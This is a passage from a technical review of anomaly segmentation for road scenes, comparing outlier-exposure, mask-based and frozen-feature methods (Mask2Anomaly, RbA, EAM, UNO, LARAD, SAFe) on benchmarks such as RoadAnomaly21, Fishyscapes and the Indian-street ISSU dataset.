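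Grcić and colleagues also measured how distance from the camera affected detection on Lost and Found. DenseHybrid's FPR95 was 0.3% between 5 and 10 metres and 6.3% between 45 and 50 metres. Over the same distances, the FPR95 of maximum softmax rose from 16.4% to 45.3%.

False alarms lower accuracy on the known classes. In a last test, on the simulated StreetHazards images, Grcić and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels and relabeled every flagged pixel as "unknown". Mean IoU on the known classes fell from 63.0% to 45.8%. Most of these papers report mean IoU on Cityscapes without any flagging, which doesn't measure this loss.

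### Residual pattern learning: leaving the network alone

In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) froze the segmentation network instead of retraining it. They attached a small module that adds a correction to the network's features before the last layers compute the logits. Segmentation can still use the uncorrected features, so known classes lose almost no accuracy.

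The module learns to leave the network's own labels unchanged on known pixels and to make the energy positive on pasted objects. If all 19 logits are equal, positive energy requires each to be below about −2.9, so no class has much support.

The training also compares the module's features for objects pasted into street scenes with its features for the original COCO pictures. It pulls the features of unknown objects together, whatever their surroundings, and pushes them away from the features of known classes. Liu and colleagues added this comparison because earlier methods worked worse when the scenery changed from city to countryside. They report improvements of around 10% in FPR95 and 7% in AP over the previous best methods.

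### Did the network learn the test objects?

Blum and colleagues hid most of the Fishyscapes test images so that nobody could train a classifier on the test objects. Outlier exposure raises the same concern if the stand-ins resemble those objects, so the team trained on void pixels instead of Pascal VOC, the source of the objects in Static. They also criticised an earlier paper by Bevandić's group for assuming access to a large set of outliers, which they considered unrealistic in an open world.

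COCO has ten animal classes, including cow, sheep and elephant, and animals are the most common anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk filtered out COCO pictures with Cityscapes objects, but did not filter out animals. They point out that the training and test datasets are separate, but acknowledge that some test objects look like things in COCO. For instance, a dog shares features with a cat.

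Tian and colleagues give the best answer. They excluded COCO images containing objects from their test sets, then limited outlier training to a random selection of the remaining classes. The table shows AP and FPR95 in percent on the Fishyscapes images, averaged over six such selections. The first row shows the energy score without outlier training.

| Share of COCO classes used | Lost and Found | Static |
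|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 |
| 1% (a single class) | 53.6 / 7.0 | 85.8 / 3.1 |
| 10% | 55.1 / 5.8 | 91.4 / 1.6 |
| 75% | 57.9 / 5.1 | 91.9 / 1.6 |

Training on a single class of stand-in outliers produced most of the improvement, even in runs where that class was irrelevant to roads, such as dining tables, laptops or clocks. A network that had only memorised what laptops look like would not detect wooden pallets on a German street, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps a narrower definition of what belongs in a street scene. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the failure of void pixels, which are surely more varied than clocks. One difference is that a pasted clock is always a clear, complete object with an exact outline.

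PEBAL's results may not hold for other methods. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), which introduced the mask-based method Mask2Anomaly, compared two random sets of 300 COCO images as outliers. DenseHybrid's performance varied much more between the two sets than Mask2Anomaly's. Shoeb and colleagues note that methods use different outlier datasets and that little research examines how this choice affects results.

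The benchmarks now accept outlier training. SegmentMeIfYouCan allows it and marks the methods that use it, and *OoDIS* explicitly permits COCO.

### Pasting artefacts and generated outliers

Even if the network doesn't memorise the objects, it may learn to detect that they were pasted in. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that pasted objects often have the wrong lighting, position or size for the scene, and that a network may learn to rely on these mismatches, which a real crate does not have.

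An outlier head from Bevandić's group shows the expected pattern. In Tian and colleagues' table of hidden Fishyscapes results, it has an AP of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 0.3% on Static, where all the objects are pasted, but an AP of 31.3% and an FPR95 of 19.0% on the real objects of Lost and Found. Smaller objects and different scenery explain part of the gap, but the FPR95 of plain softmax is only five points worse on Lost and Found than on Static.

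But artefacts can't explain all of outlier training's success. Lost and Found and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets contain only real objects, and the retrained networks still beat softmax on them by a wide margin. In addition, the maximised entropy method used whole COCO pictures for training, with no pasting.

Blending COCO objects into Cityscapes was still common in 2025, for example in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Other recent work generates the stand-ins. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* uses a diffusion model to create objects from text prompts, which gives more variety than a fixed set of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used ChatGPT to suggest objects that would be unusual in a street, then Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to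 paint them into street scenes, either on empty road or in place of a known object. The generator is given part of the surrounding scene, which should help it match the lighting. *ClimaOoD* (2025) provides more than 10,000 labeled synthetic images, covering six driving scenarios and various weather conditions, and reports that training on them improves detection.

Generated objects may have their own artefacts, and a list from ChatGPT is still a guess about what will appear on a road. Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2023) raise the second problem in *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation*, arguing that chosen outliers bias a network towards whatever an engineer considers likely. They made their own stand-ins from 500 Cityscapes training images, keeping 12 randomly chosen classes sharp and blurring everything else until it was unrecognisable. They then trained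 the network for high entropy on the blurred parts. These stand-ins have realistic sizes and positions, but a network could learn to react to blur, which also affects ordinary distant objects.

*LARAD* also reuses Cityscapes, but without blurring. Its training set of over 6,000 images shows static background objects from Cityscapes moved onto the road. People removed images where an object floated or had the wrong perspective. The objects' texture comes from the same kind of scene, so they are anomalous mainly because of their position. This suits RoadObstacle21 better than RoadAnomaly21, where anomalies can appear anywhere in the image.

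## Why did scoring whole regions help?

Most of the networks described so far choose a class for each pixel separately. Mask-based methods build on networks that divide the image into regions and then choose one class for each region. These networks can leave a pixel out of every region, so a method can look for unknown objects, such as crates, among the pixels that aren't part of a road, car or other known region.

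In 2023, four methods that score whole regions reached an AP of about 90% or more on RoadAnomaly21. Scoring regions explains only part of the improvement, because most of these methods also used newer backbones and some used extra training data.

### How a mask network labels a pixel

All four methods use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that Bowen Cheng and colleagues published in 2022. Its backbone passes image features to a second part, the pixel decoder, which turns them into detailed features for each pixel. The network also has a set of queries, usually 100. A query is a list of numbers learned in training, which the network adjusts to each new image and then converts into two outputs:

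- a mask, which gives every pixel a membership between 0 and 1 in the query's region
- one set of class probabilities for the whole region, covering the 19 known classes and "no object"

Let $m_i$ be a pixel's membership in region $i$, and $p_i(c)$ the probability that the region has class $c$. The pixel's score for that class is

$$L_c = \sum_i m_i\,p_i(c)$$

where the sum runs over all the queries. The network ignores the "no object" probabilities at this stage and gives the pixel the known class with the highest score.

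In the training that *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) describes, an algorithm pairs each labelled region of an image with the query that fits it best, and the network adjusts that query's mask and class to match the region. The leftover queries learn to output "no object".

Suppose a toy network finds two regions, one with a 98% probability of being road and the other with a 98% probability of being sidewalk. In both cases, the remaining 2% is the probability of "no object".

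| Pixel | Membership in road region | Membership in sidewalk region | "Road" score | "Sidewalk" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Kerb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Crate | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The network computes each membership separately, so a pixel's memberships don't have to sum to one, and the crate pixel can have a low score for every class. A per-pixel softmax can't express this, because it has to distribute 100% among the classes. If we divided the crate's two scores by their total, they would become 67% road and 33% sidewalk, and nothing would show that the pixel fits neither region.

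### Four scores for the same pixel

Mask2Anomaly uses the simplest of the four scores, one minus the highest class score:

$$s_{\text{Mask2Anomaly}} = 1 - \max_c L_c$$

This is MaxLogit with the combined scores in place of the logits. It has the same weakness at borders, where two regions share a pixel and neither score is high.

In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues first checked what Mask2Former's queries had learned. They trained the network on Cityscapes and ran it on driving images from BDD100K. For each known class, a single query made most of the confident predictions. When they segmented Cityscapes images with only that query for each class, accuracy hardly changed for most classes, though it dropped for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. The network therefore behaves roughly like a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class.

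An unknown object should get a "no" from all of them, so Nayal and colleagues named their score RbA, for "rejected by all":

$$s_{\text{RbA}} = -\sum_c \tanh(L_c)$$

The function tanh turns each positive score into a number between 0 and 1. RbA adds up the class scores instead of taking the highest, so a kerb that is half road and half sidewalk counts as something the known classes explain well.

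Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, proposed a score called EAM, which measures the uncertainty of each region before combining the regions:

$$s_{\text{EAM}} = -\sum_i m_i \max_c p_i(c)$$

A kerb pixel gets a low anomaly score here too, because it lies between two regions that both have a clear class.

Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, looked for pixels outside every known region:

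$$s_{\text{reject}} = \min_{i \in I}\left(1 - m_i \max_c p_i(c)\right)$$

The set $I$ contains the regions whose most likely class is a known one. To suppress borders, the method sets the score to 0.001 for any pixel whose membership exceeds 0.1 in two known regions.

The scores for the three pixels in the example are:

| Score | Middle of the road | Kerb | Crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
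| RbA | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.06 |
| EAM | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.06 |
| Maskomaly, rejection and border steps | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.96 |

All four rank the crate highest. The last three also no longer rate the kerb as suspicious, but they can miss an unknown object that slightly resembles several classes, like the dog that a network split into "person", "vegetation" and "terrain". If five classes each had a score of 0.2, RbA would be −0.99, which is more normal than the middle of the road. Maskomaly's border rule would also erase a crate pixel with a membership of 0.15 in both the road and the sidewalk.

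Maskomaly has a second part, which looks for regions that fit an unknown object. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that some queries of an ordinary Mask2Former outline anomalies, although the network normally discards their masks. They call this set of queries $A$ and compute

$$s_{\text{accept}} = \max_{i \in A} m_i\,p_i(\text{no object})$$

The researchers could not use class probabilities to reliably identify the queries whose masks cover anomalies, so they picked the queries whose masks overlapped best with the anomalies in the ten labelled validation images of RoadAnomaly21. The final score is 60% rejection and 40% acceptance.

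The Maskomaly paper calls its method zero-shot because it requires no training on anomalies, but this selection uses labelled anomalies from the same benchmark. The same images were also used to choose some extra queries that respond to the ground. With rejection and border suppression alone, the AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 58.4%. Adding the acceptance score and the ground queries raised it to 93.4%, so even ten images evidently supplied a lot of useful information.

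### Changing the network

Mask2Anomaly also changes the network and its training. When an ordinary Mask2Former refines a query, it uses only the pixels inside the region that the query produced in the previous step. This speeds up training, but it can make the network miss an anomaly outside that region. Global mask attention adds a second term for the pixels outside:

$$X_{\text{out}} = \text{softmax}(M^F + QK^T)V + \text{softmax}(M^B + QK^T)V + X_{\text{in}}$$

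Here $X_{\text{in}}$ holds the current queries, $Q$ is computed from them, and $K$ and $V$ are computed from the image. The mask $M^F$ is 0 inside the region and $-\infty$ outside, so pixels outside the region get no weight after the softmax, and $M^B$ does the opposite.

The second change is contrastive training on stand-in outliers, for which Rai and colleagues pasted objects from 300 COCO pictures into street scenes. The extra loss for a pixel with anomaly score $s$ is

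$$\ell = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 & \text{for a known pixel}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,0.75 - s)^2 & \text{for a pasted pixel}\end{cases}$$

This pushes the scores of known pixels towards 0 and those of pasted pixels to at least 0.75. (Rai and colleagues print $-\max_c L_c$ where the formula above has $s$. Taken literally, their version would push known pixels out of every region.)

Finally, a filter sets the anomaly score to zero in regions that the network confidently labels as background, such as building, sky or vegetation, but not in regions labeled as road. The filter is based on the assumption that unknown objects are countable things, often on the road, so it would also zero the score of a load of hay that the network confidently labels "vegetation".

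*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, the first paper on Mask2Anomaly, reports what happens on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images without each part:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mask2Former | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Without global attention | 57.2% | 31.9% |
| Without contrastive training | 35.1% | 87.1% |
| Without the background filter | 69.0% | 24.1% |

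The stand-in outliers made the largest difference. In the first row, ordinary Mask2Former with the same simple score had about the same AP as softmax and MaxLogit on older networks, so a mask network is not automatically good at this task.

The effect of global attention is harder to judge. AP rose from 10.6% to 32.4% when it was used alone, but that network also seems to have had a different backbone set-up. Mask2Anomaly's backbone was trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and then frozen, which left 23 million parameters to train, compared with 44 million in the ordinary version.

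### Results with and without stand-in outliers

The table compares the four methods with two per-pixel methods trained on stand-in outliers. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Stand-in outliers | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | No | 76.3 / 93.9 | 66.9 / 17.9 | 52.0 / 20.5 |
| RbA | No | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 61.0 / 10.6 |
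| Maskomaly | No | 93.4 / 6.9 | – | – |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 41.3 / 37.7 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.0 / 9.8 | 87.1 / 0.2 | 63.8 / 6.1 |
| EAM | Yes | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 | 81.5 / 4.2 |
| RbA | Yes | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 | 69.4 / 9.5 |

Even without training on stand-in outliers, RbA had a higher AP than maximised entropy on all three datasets. The lead was less than three points on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, but about 20 points on the Fishyscapes images. Nayal and colleagues list 41.3% for maximised entropy there, slightly less than the 44.3% that Chan and colleagues reported. Retraining RbA on pasted COCO objects changed 0.21% of the network's parameters and lowered the mIoU on the known classes by 0.05 points.

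Component F1 also improved. On RoadAnomaly21, it was 28.7% for maximised entropy and 31.1% for DenseHybrid, compared with 46.8% for RbA, 48.6% for Mask2Anomaly and 60.9% for EAM with stand-in outliers. On RoadObstacle21, Mask2Anomaly reached 69.8%. The 2022 obstacle detector that Lis and colleagues trained with perspective maps had already reached 67.1%, so scoring regions is not the only way to find whole obstacles.

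EAM's improvement with stand-in outliers may have come from the outliers, from the Mapillary Vistas street images that Grcić and colleagues also added to its training, or from both. In *Supplementary Material for “RbA”* (2023), adding Mapillary images raised RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly21 from 90.9% to 94.5% and lowered its FPR95 from 11.6% to 4.6%. Maskomaly's comparison table lists the 94.5% without mentioning the extra street images.

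Results on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found images are much weaker. Without stand-in outliers, EAM had an AP of 9.4%, compared with 52.0% on the public part, and an FPR95 of 41.5%. Jung and colleagues' standardised MaxLogit, which also uses no stand-in outliers, had an AP of 31.7% and an FPR95 of 21.9% on the hidden images. With stand-in outliers, EAM's AP rose to 63.5%, the best in Grcić and colleagues' comparison, but its FPR95 was still 39.2%. Mask2Anomaly had a lower AP of 46.0% but a much better FPR95 of 4.4%.

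Ackermann and Sakaridis also measured how much leeway there is in choosing a threshold, by finding the longest range of thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, over which the F1 score stays above 60%. On the 60 web photographs from 2019, the range was 0.67 long for Maskomaly and 0.25 for maximised entropy, although maximised entropy had the higher AP in their test (79.7% against 70.9%). Most memberships in a mask network are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold relabels few pixels. However, stretching the scale of a method's scores would change the length of the range without changing AP.

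False alarms still lower scores on the known classes. When Rai and colleagues repeated DenseHybrid's StreetHazards test, in which flagged pixels count as "unknown", Mask2Anomaly's mIoU fell from 72.3% to 59.8%. This loss of 12.5 points is smaller than DenseHybrid's 17.2, though the two methods used different networks.

### Regions or stronger backbones?

RbA, EAM and Maskomaly all used Swin, a transformer backbone newer than those in most of the per-pixel methods. To separate the effect of the backbone from that of the regions, Grcić and colleagues removed Mask2Former's mask decoder and predicted a class for each pixel instead. The versions with and without the decoder both used Swin-L and no stand-in outliers, and they were nearly equally accurate on Cityscapes. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent, with MaxLogit on an older per-pixel network for comparison.

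| Network | Web photographs from 2019 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | Fishyscapes Static, public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older per-pixel network, MaxLogit | 19.0 / 70.5 | 14.6 / 42.2 | 38.6 / 18.3 |
| Swin-L, per pixel | 49.3 / 31.0 | 2.5 / 56.7 | 11.5 / 34.8 |
| Swin-L, regions with EAM | 66.7 / 13.4 | 52.0 / 20.5 | 87.3 / 2.1 |

On the web photographs, the newer per-pixel network had an AP 30 points higher than the older one, and scoring whole regions added another 17 points. The better backbone, including its pre-training, therefore seems to explain most of the improvement on these varied scenes.

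On the Fishyscapes images, the whole improvement came with the switch from scoring pixels to scoring regions. But the newer per-pixel network did worse on those images than the older one, so it is a weak baseline, and comparing region scoring against it may exaggerate the benefit. EAM's poor result on the hidden images is another reason for caution.

Tests with other backbones show that scoring whole regions works well only with good features. Nayal and colleagues tried RbA with WideResNet-38, the older backbone that DenseHybrid used. With stand-in outliers, RbA had an AP of 44.6% and an FPR95 of 13.4% on the public Lost and Found images, while DenseHybrid reached 63.8% and 6.1% without regions. RbA beat DenseHybrid on AP only with a newer backbone.

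Smaller mask networks do benefit from scoring whole regions. With the old and fairly small ResNet-50 backbone, Grcić and colleagues measured an AP of 1.3% for the per-pixel version and 20.8% for EAM on the same images.

Nayal and colleagues also applied older scoring rules to Mask2Former. The table compares their results with those published for the original per-pixel networks. PEBAL and DenseHybrid use stand-in outliers, while MaxLogit does not. AP and FPR95 are in percent.

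| Scoring rule and network | Web photographs from 2019 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit, per pixel | 19.0 / 70.5 | 14.6 / 42.2 |
| MaxLogit, Mask2Former | 77.3 / 16.9 | 58.5 / 22.1 |
| PEBAL, per pixel | 45.1 / 44.6 | 58.8 / 4.8 |
| PEBAL, Mask2Former | 79.0 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 25.6 |
| DenseHybrid, per pixel | 31.4 / 64.0 | 63.8 / 6.1 |
| DenseHybrid, Mask2Former | 78.6 / 12.3 | 36.9 / 21.1 |

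Every rule improved greatly on the web photographs. Ackermann and Sakaridis list a better result for the original DenseHybrid there (63.9% and 43.2%), but it is still worse than the Mask2Former version's. On Lost and Found, only MaxLogit clearly improved. PEBAL's FPR95 became much worse, and DenseHybrid got worse on both measures. Nayal and colleagues ran these versions with their own settings, so the original developers might have got better results.

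The scoring formula matters less than the network. Without stand-in outliers, RbA beat MaxLogit on the same network by only 1 to 2.5 points of AP. It helped more with FPR95, which fell from 22.1% to 10.6% on Lost and Found. This fits the idea that RbA mainly removes false alarms at borders.

*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* provides some evidence on whether it matters that a pixel can belong to no region. The paper tested applying a softmax to Mask2Anomaly's combined scores, which forces the class probabilities to sum to one again. Averaged over five datasets, this lowered AP only from 85.6% to 84.2%, but roughly doubled FPR95, from 5.5% to 10.8%.

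The loss of AP is small because the softmax keeps most of the ranking. In the earlier example, the crate's class scores are all close to zero, so a softmax would give every class nearly the same probability, whereas one score stands out for the road pixel. The test therefore provides little evidence about a network trained from the start to divide up every pixel. Replacing the separate memberships with a softmax lowered the average AP much more, to 21.1%, but a bad result was likely anyway because the network had not learned to work that way.

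Precise outlines don't seem to be the main benefit either. In the RbA supplement, adding decoder layers to Mask2Former improved its masks but made its region classes less accurate, and anomaly detection got worse. Nayal and colleagues therefore used one layer instead of the usual nine. More queries did help, though: in Grcić and colleagues' tests, going from 19 to 100 raised AP on the public Lost and Found images from 33.5% to 52.0%.

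### What the void pixels add

Mask2Former's treatment of void pixels may explain some of the advantage. Grcić and colleagues trained EAM on stand-in outliers by pasting objects into street scenes and labelling them void. This would do nothing in an ordinary per-pixel network, because the usual loss skips void pixels. In Mask2Former, void pixels lie outside every labelled region, and the loss penalises any predicted region that includes them.

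The void pixels already in Cityscapes should have the same effect. If so, even a mask network trained without stand-in outliers has learned to leave some suitcases and trash bins out of its regions. That could also be why Maskomaly found queries that outline unknown objects. A per-pixel network is not trained to do this, so a comparison of the two "without outlier training" is not quite equal.

The pasted material doesn't have to be an unknown object. Grcić and colleagues tried three sources and measured AP and FPR95 in percent:

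| Pasted material | Web photographs from 2019 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 / 13.4 | 52.0 / 20.5 |
| Square patches of other street images | 69.7 / 8.8 | 77.0 / 10.1 |
| Patches from a generative model trained on street images | 68.9 / 8.4 | 80.6 / 4.5 |
| Objects from ADE20K | 69.4 / 7.7 | 81.5 / 4.2 |

Pasting random squares of road and building gave most of the improvement in AP on Lost and Found. The network probably learned to exclude anything that doesn't fit its surroundings. PEBAL similarly improved after training on pasted clocks or laptops. Some of the difference from the first row may come from the Mapillary images, which Grcić and colleagues used only for the versions with pasted material.

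### Unknown objects inside known regions

All these methods depend on the network leaving the unknown object out of its known regions, but the network often includes it in one. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than half of the unknown objects' pixels belonged to a region with a known class. Grcić and colleagues saw the same problem in a plot of each pixel's highest membership value. Almost all known pixels had a high value, while the unknown pixels formed two groups. One group had low values and was easy to detect, but the other had values as high as those of the known pixels.

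This can make FPR95 very bad even when AP is good. EAM without stand-in outliers had a false positive rate of 20% on RoadAnomaly21 when it caught 90% of the anomalous pixels. Catching 95% raised the rate to 93.9%, about the same as guessing, because the lowest-scoring 5% of the anomalous pixels had lower anomaly scores than most of the street.

Each region also gets a single class, so a wrong class can hide an entire object. The RbA supplement shows tractors and boats that the network partly or wholly classifies as known vehicles, and distant animals that it labels "person". It also shows a toy car on the road that the network confidently labels "car". The label is arguably correct, but the toy is still an obstacle. Nayal and colleagues point out that a small car in an image may be a toy nearby or a real car far away, so telling them apart may require information about depth or scale.

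Mask2Anomaly misses some very small objects, and in one example it flags a pothole, which the benchmark counts as a false alarm even though the warning might be useful to a driver. The RbA supplement also includes road images taken in bad weather and poor light, where RbA raises fewer false alarms than PEBAL and detects objects more consistently than DenseHybrid. These images were selected and have no separate scores, so they are weak evidence that scoring regions solves the problem of weather.

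### Later mask-based methods

Mask networks soon became the usual starting point. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues note that five of the top seven methods on one benchmark depend on Mask2Former.

UNO, one of the later methods, adds an outlier class to the 19 known classes. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, argue that training a network to be unsure about stand-in outliers mixes up uncertainty about the known classes with recognition of an outlier. UNO's anomaly score combines uncertainty about the known classes with the probability of the outlier class. A tractor that looks like a truck could still get a high score if it also resembles the stand-in outliers. Shoeb and colleagues describe UNO as an extension of EAM with an additional query for unknown objects.

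Other methods use language through the image-text network CLIP. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) adds MaskCLIP, a segmentation method based on CLIP, to Mask2Anomaly's architecture. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines CLIP with queries. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) presents Clipomaly, which extends the vocabulary beyond the known classes. A larger vocabulary could help with a tractor, which has its own name and a distinctive shape, but it would help less with the toy car unless the image also shows the car's size.

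## Do the better scores hold on new roads and new objects?

By late 2026, the best methods had nearly perfect pixel scores on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. Tests on Indian streets show that several of them also detect new objects well, as long as the roads resemble those in their training images. On unfamiliar roads, most of them can't find the last fifth of the unknown pixels without flagging most of the image.

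### The leading scores

Two papers from 2026, *LARAD* and *SAFe*, list the highest scores on the SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |
| RbA with extra street images | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |

These scores leave little room for improvement. At SAFe's FPR95 on RoadObstacle21, a method wrongly flags about one pixel for every seven it flags correctly. On RoadAnomaly21, the top three APs are within 0.7 points of each other. Their order means little, because an average photograph in that set holds 1% of the anomalous pixels, and missing the objects in one photograph can lower AP by about a point.

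Methods have more room to improve on scores that count objects, such as component F1. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) reports that the best component F1 at that time was 60.9% on RoadAnomaly21 and 75.0% on RoadObstacle21.

UNO has the best AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found in the same supplement, at 74.8%. Later comparisons are harder to interpret. *LARAD* lists Mask2Anomaly's score on the hidden images next to RbA's on the public ones. It also reports an AP of 93.6% for PixOOD, while *SAFe* reports 40.6%. *LARAD* cites a 2026 version of PixOOD and *SAFe* cites the 2024 version, so the method may have improved, but both papers list the same SegmentMeIfYouCan scores for it. The LARAD method has an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 11.6%.

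Familiarity with the test images may explain a little of the progress. The LARAD paper compared versions of its method on the 60 web photographs from 2019, which have public labels. The SAFe paper did the same with those photographs and the public Fishyscapes images. Some of the 2019 photographs are also in RoadAnomaly21's test set. Choosing the version that does best on these photographs can raise the test score, even if the method was never trained on them.

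### How LARAD and SAFe work

LARAD is a mask-based method trained on stand-in outliers. A frozen mask network first segments the image and scores each pixel as one minus its highest class score. The method then marks every patch that scores above 0.1 as suspicious. A second, trainable branch has its own queries, which produce masks for unknown objects using only the suspicious patches. Before the queries use these patches, neighbouring patches exchange information, so the features of a patch showing a trash bin also reflect the road around it.

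On the 2019 photographs, training on pasted COCO objects alone gave an AP of 89.4%. Adding KITTI-AR, another set of road anomalies, raised it to 92.1%. Adding LARAD's own images, with background objects moved onto the road, raised it to 94.1%. Each step also added training images, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from learning which objects don't belong on a road.

LARAD nevertheless trails the other leading methods on RoadObstacle21, where every object lies on the road. LARAD's designers attribute its similar weakness on Fishyscapes Lost and Found to very small, isolated obstacles. Their failure examples also include false alarms on a carriage and distant mountains.

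SAFe learns which features are typical of each known class without using stand-in outliers. It does this with frozen networks from the DINOv3 family, and gives a pixel a high anomaly score if its features are unlikely for every known class. It then averages the scores within outlines produced by SAM3, a general segmentation network. Finally, it gives the lowest score to everything SAM3 recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

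The first step resembles Blum and colleagues' learned embedding density, which had an AP of only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Better features seem to explain much of the difference. A simplified version of SAFe had an average AP across three public datasets of 27.6% with features from a Swin-L network trained on ImageNet, and 77.5% with features from DINOv3.

### ISSU: crowded streets with two kinds of label

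*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a collection of images from Indian streets crowded with vehicles, pedestrians and roadside shops. The labels cover the 19 known classes and the anomalies, which include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. Only objects on the road or within about two metres of it count as anomalies. Auto-rickshaws are labelled void because they are common there.

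The dataset has 3,436 training images without anomalies and two test sets. One has 980 images from the same sources as the training images. The other has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 short video clips, recorded with a consumer dashcam.

This design lets researchers measure the effect of new objects separately from the effect of new roads. A network trained on ISSU's own training images has to find unknown objects on a familiar kind of road, while one trained on Cityscapes has to find the same objects on unfamiliar roads.

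Laskar and colleagues tested two reconstruction methods, several mask-based methods, and PixOOD, which looks for unusual features in a frozen DINOv2 network. The table shows a selection of results, with SAFe's taken from its own paper. Each cell gives FPR95 and, where available, component F1, both in percent and scored on the whole scene.

| Method | Still images, trained on ISSU | Still images, trained on Cityscapes | Dashcam, trained on ISSU | Dashcam, trained on Cityscapes |
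|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net (reconstruction) | 56.1 / 1.7 | 55.7 / 3.2 | 58.7 / 1.2 | 69.5 / 1.2 |
| PixOOD (frozen features) | 39.4 / 1.9 | 73.7 / 1.8 | 56.5 / 1.4 | 80.7 / 1.4 |
| SAFe (frozen features) | 17.7 / – | 16.9 / – | 19.0 / – | 20.4 / – |
| RbA without stand-in outliers | 73.4 / 15.3 | 97.3 / 11.2 | 94.9 / 10.7 | 98.5 / 5.7 |
| RbA with stand-in outliers | 3.9 / 20.2 | 80.7 / 9.6 | 29.4 / 11.2 | 91.6 / 5.3 |
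| EAM with stand-in outliers | 4.2 / 20.7 | 95.4 / 21.5 | 91.4 / 14.7 | 96.4 / 10.6 |
| UNO with stand-in outliers | 3.0 / 27.7 | 93.0 / 27.8 | 89.7 / 16.6 | 92.4 / 18.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly with stand-in outliers | 66.9 / 9.0 | 79.8 / 10.8 | 78.6 / 5.4 | 91.9 / 4.4 |

When trained on local images, RbA, EAM and UNO had an FPR95 of 3% to 4% on the still images. When they were trained on Cityscapes, their FPR95 was 81% to 95%, and guessing would give 95%. Stand-in outliers helped RbA a lot on familiar roads, but much less on unfamiliar ones.

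Component F1 changed less, halving for RbA but staying at about 28% for UNO and 21% for EAM. According to the supplement, RbA and UNO detect about 80% of the anomalous pixels on unfamiliar roads at a false positive rate of 15% or less. Lowering the threshold further detects almost no more of them until most of the image is flagged, which is why their FPR95 is so high. The remaining 20% or so of anomalous pixels include whole objects that the methods score as normal.

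Setting the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels would therefore ruin the segmentation of everything else. On the still images, counting flagged pixels as errors lowered UNO's mIoU on the known classes from 73.7% to 68.4% with local training, and from 68.1% to 12.0% with Cityscapes training.

SAFe's FPR95 hardly depends on the training images, but its AP on the still images fell from 58.8% to 32.1% when SAFe was trained on Cityscapes, while UNO's fell from 71.4% to 55.5%. SAFe is better at finding the hardest objects, but its highest scores include more false alarms. Even an FPR95 of 20.4% on the dashcam frames means about 15 wrongly flagged pixels for every correct one.

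### Scoring only the road

Ignoring everything off the road makes the task easier, mainly for methods that use frozen features. The cells give AP and FPR95 in percent, and the two mask-based methods use stand-in outliers.

| Method | Still images, trained on ISSU | Still images, trained on Cityscapes | Dashcam, trained on ISSU | Dashcam, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 85.7 / 8.4 | 80.7 / 11.9 | 52.1 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 41.6 |
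| PixOOD | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |
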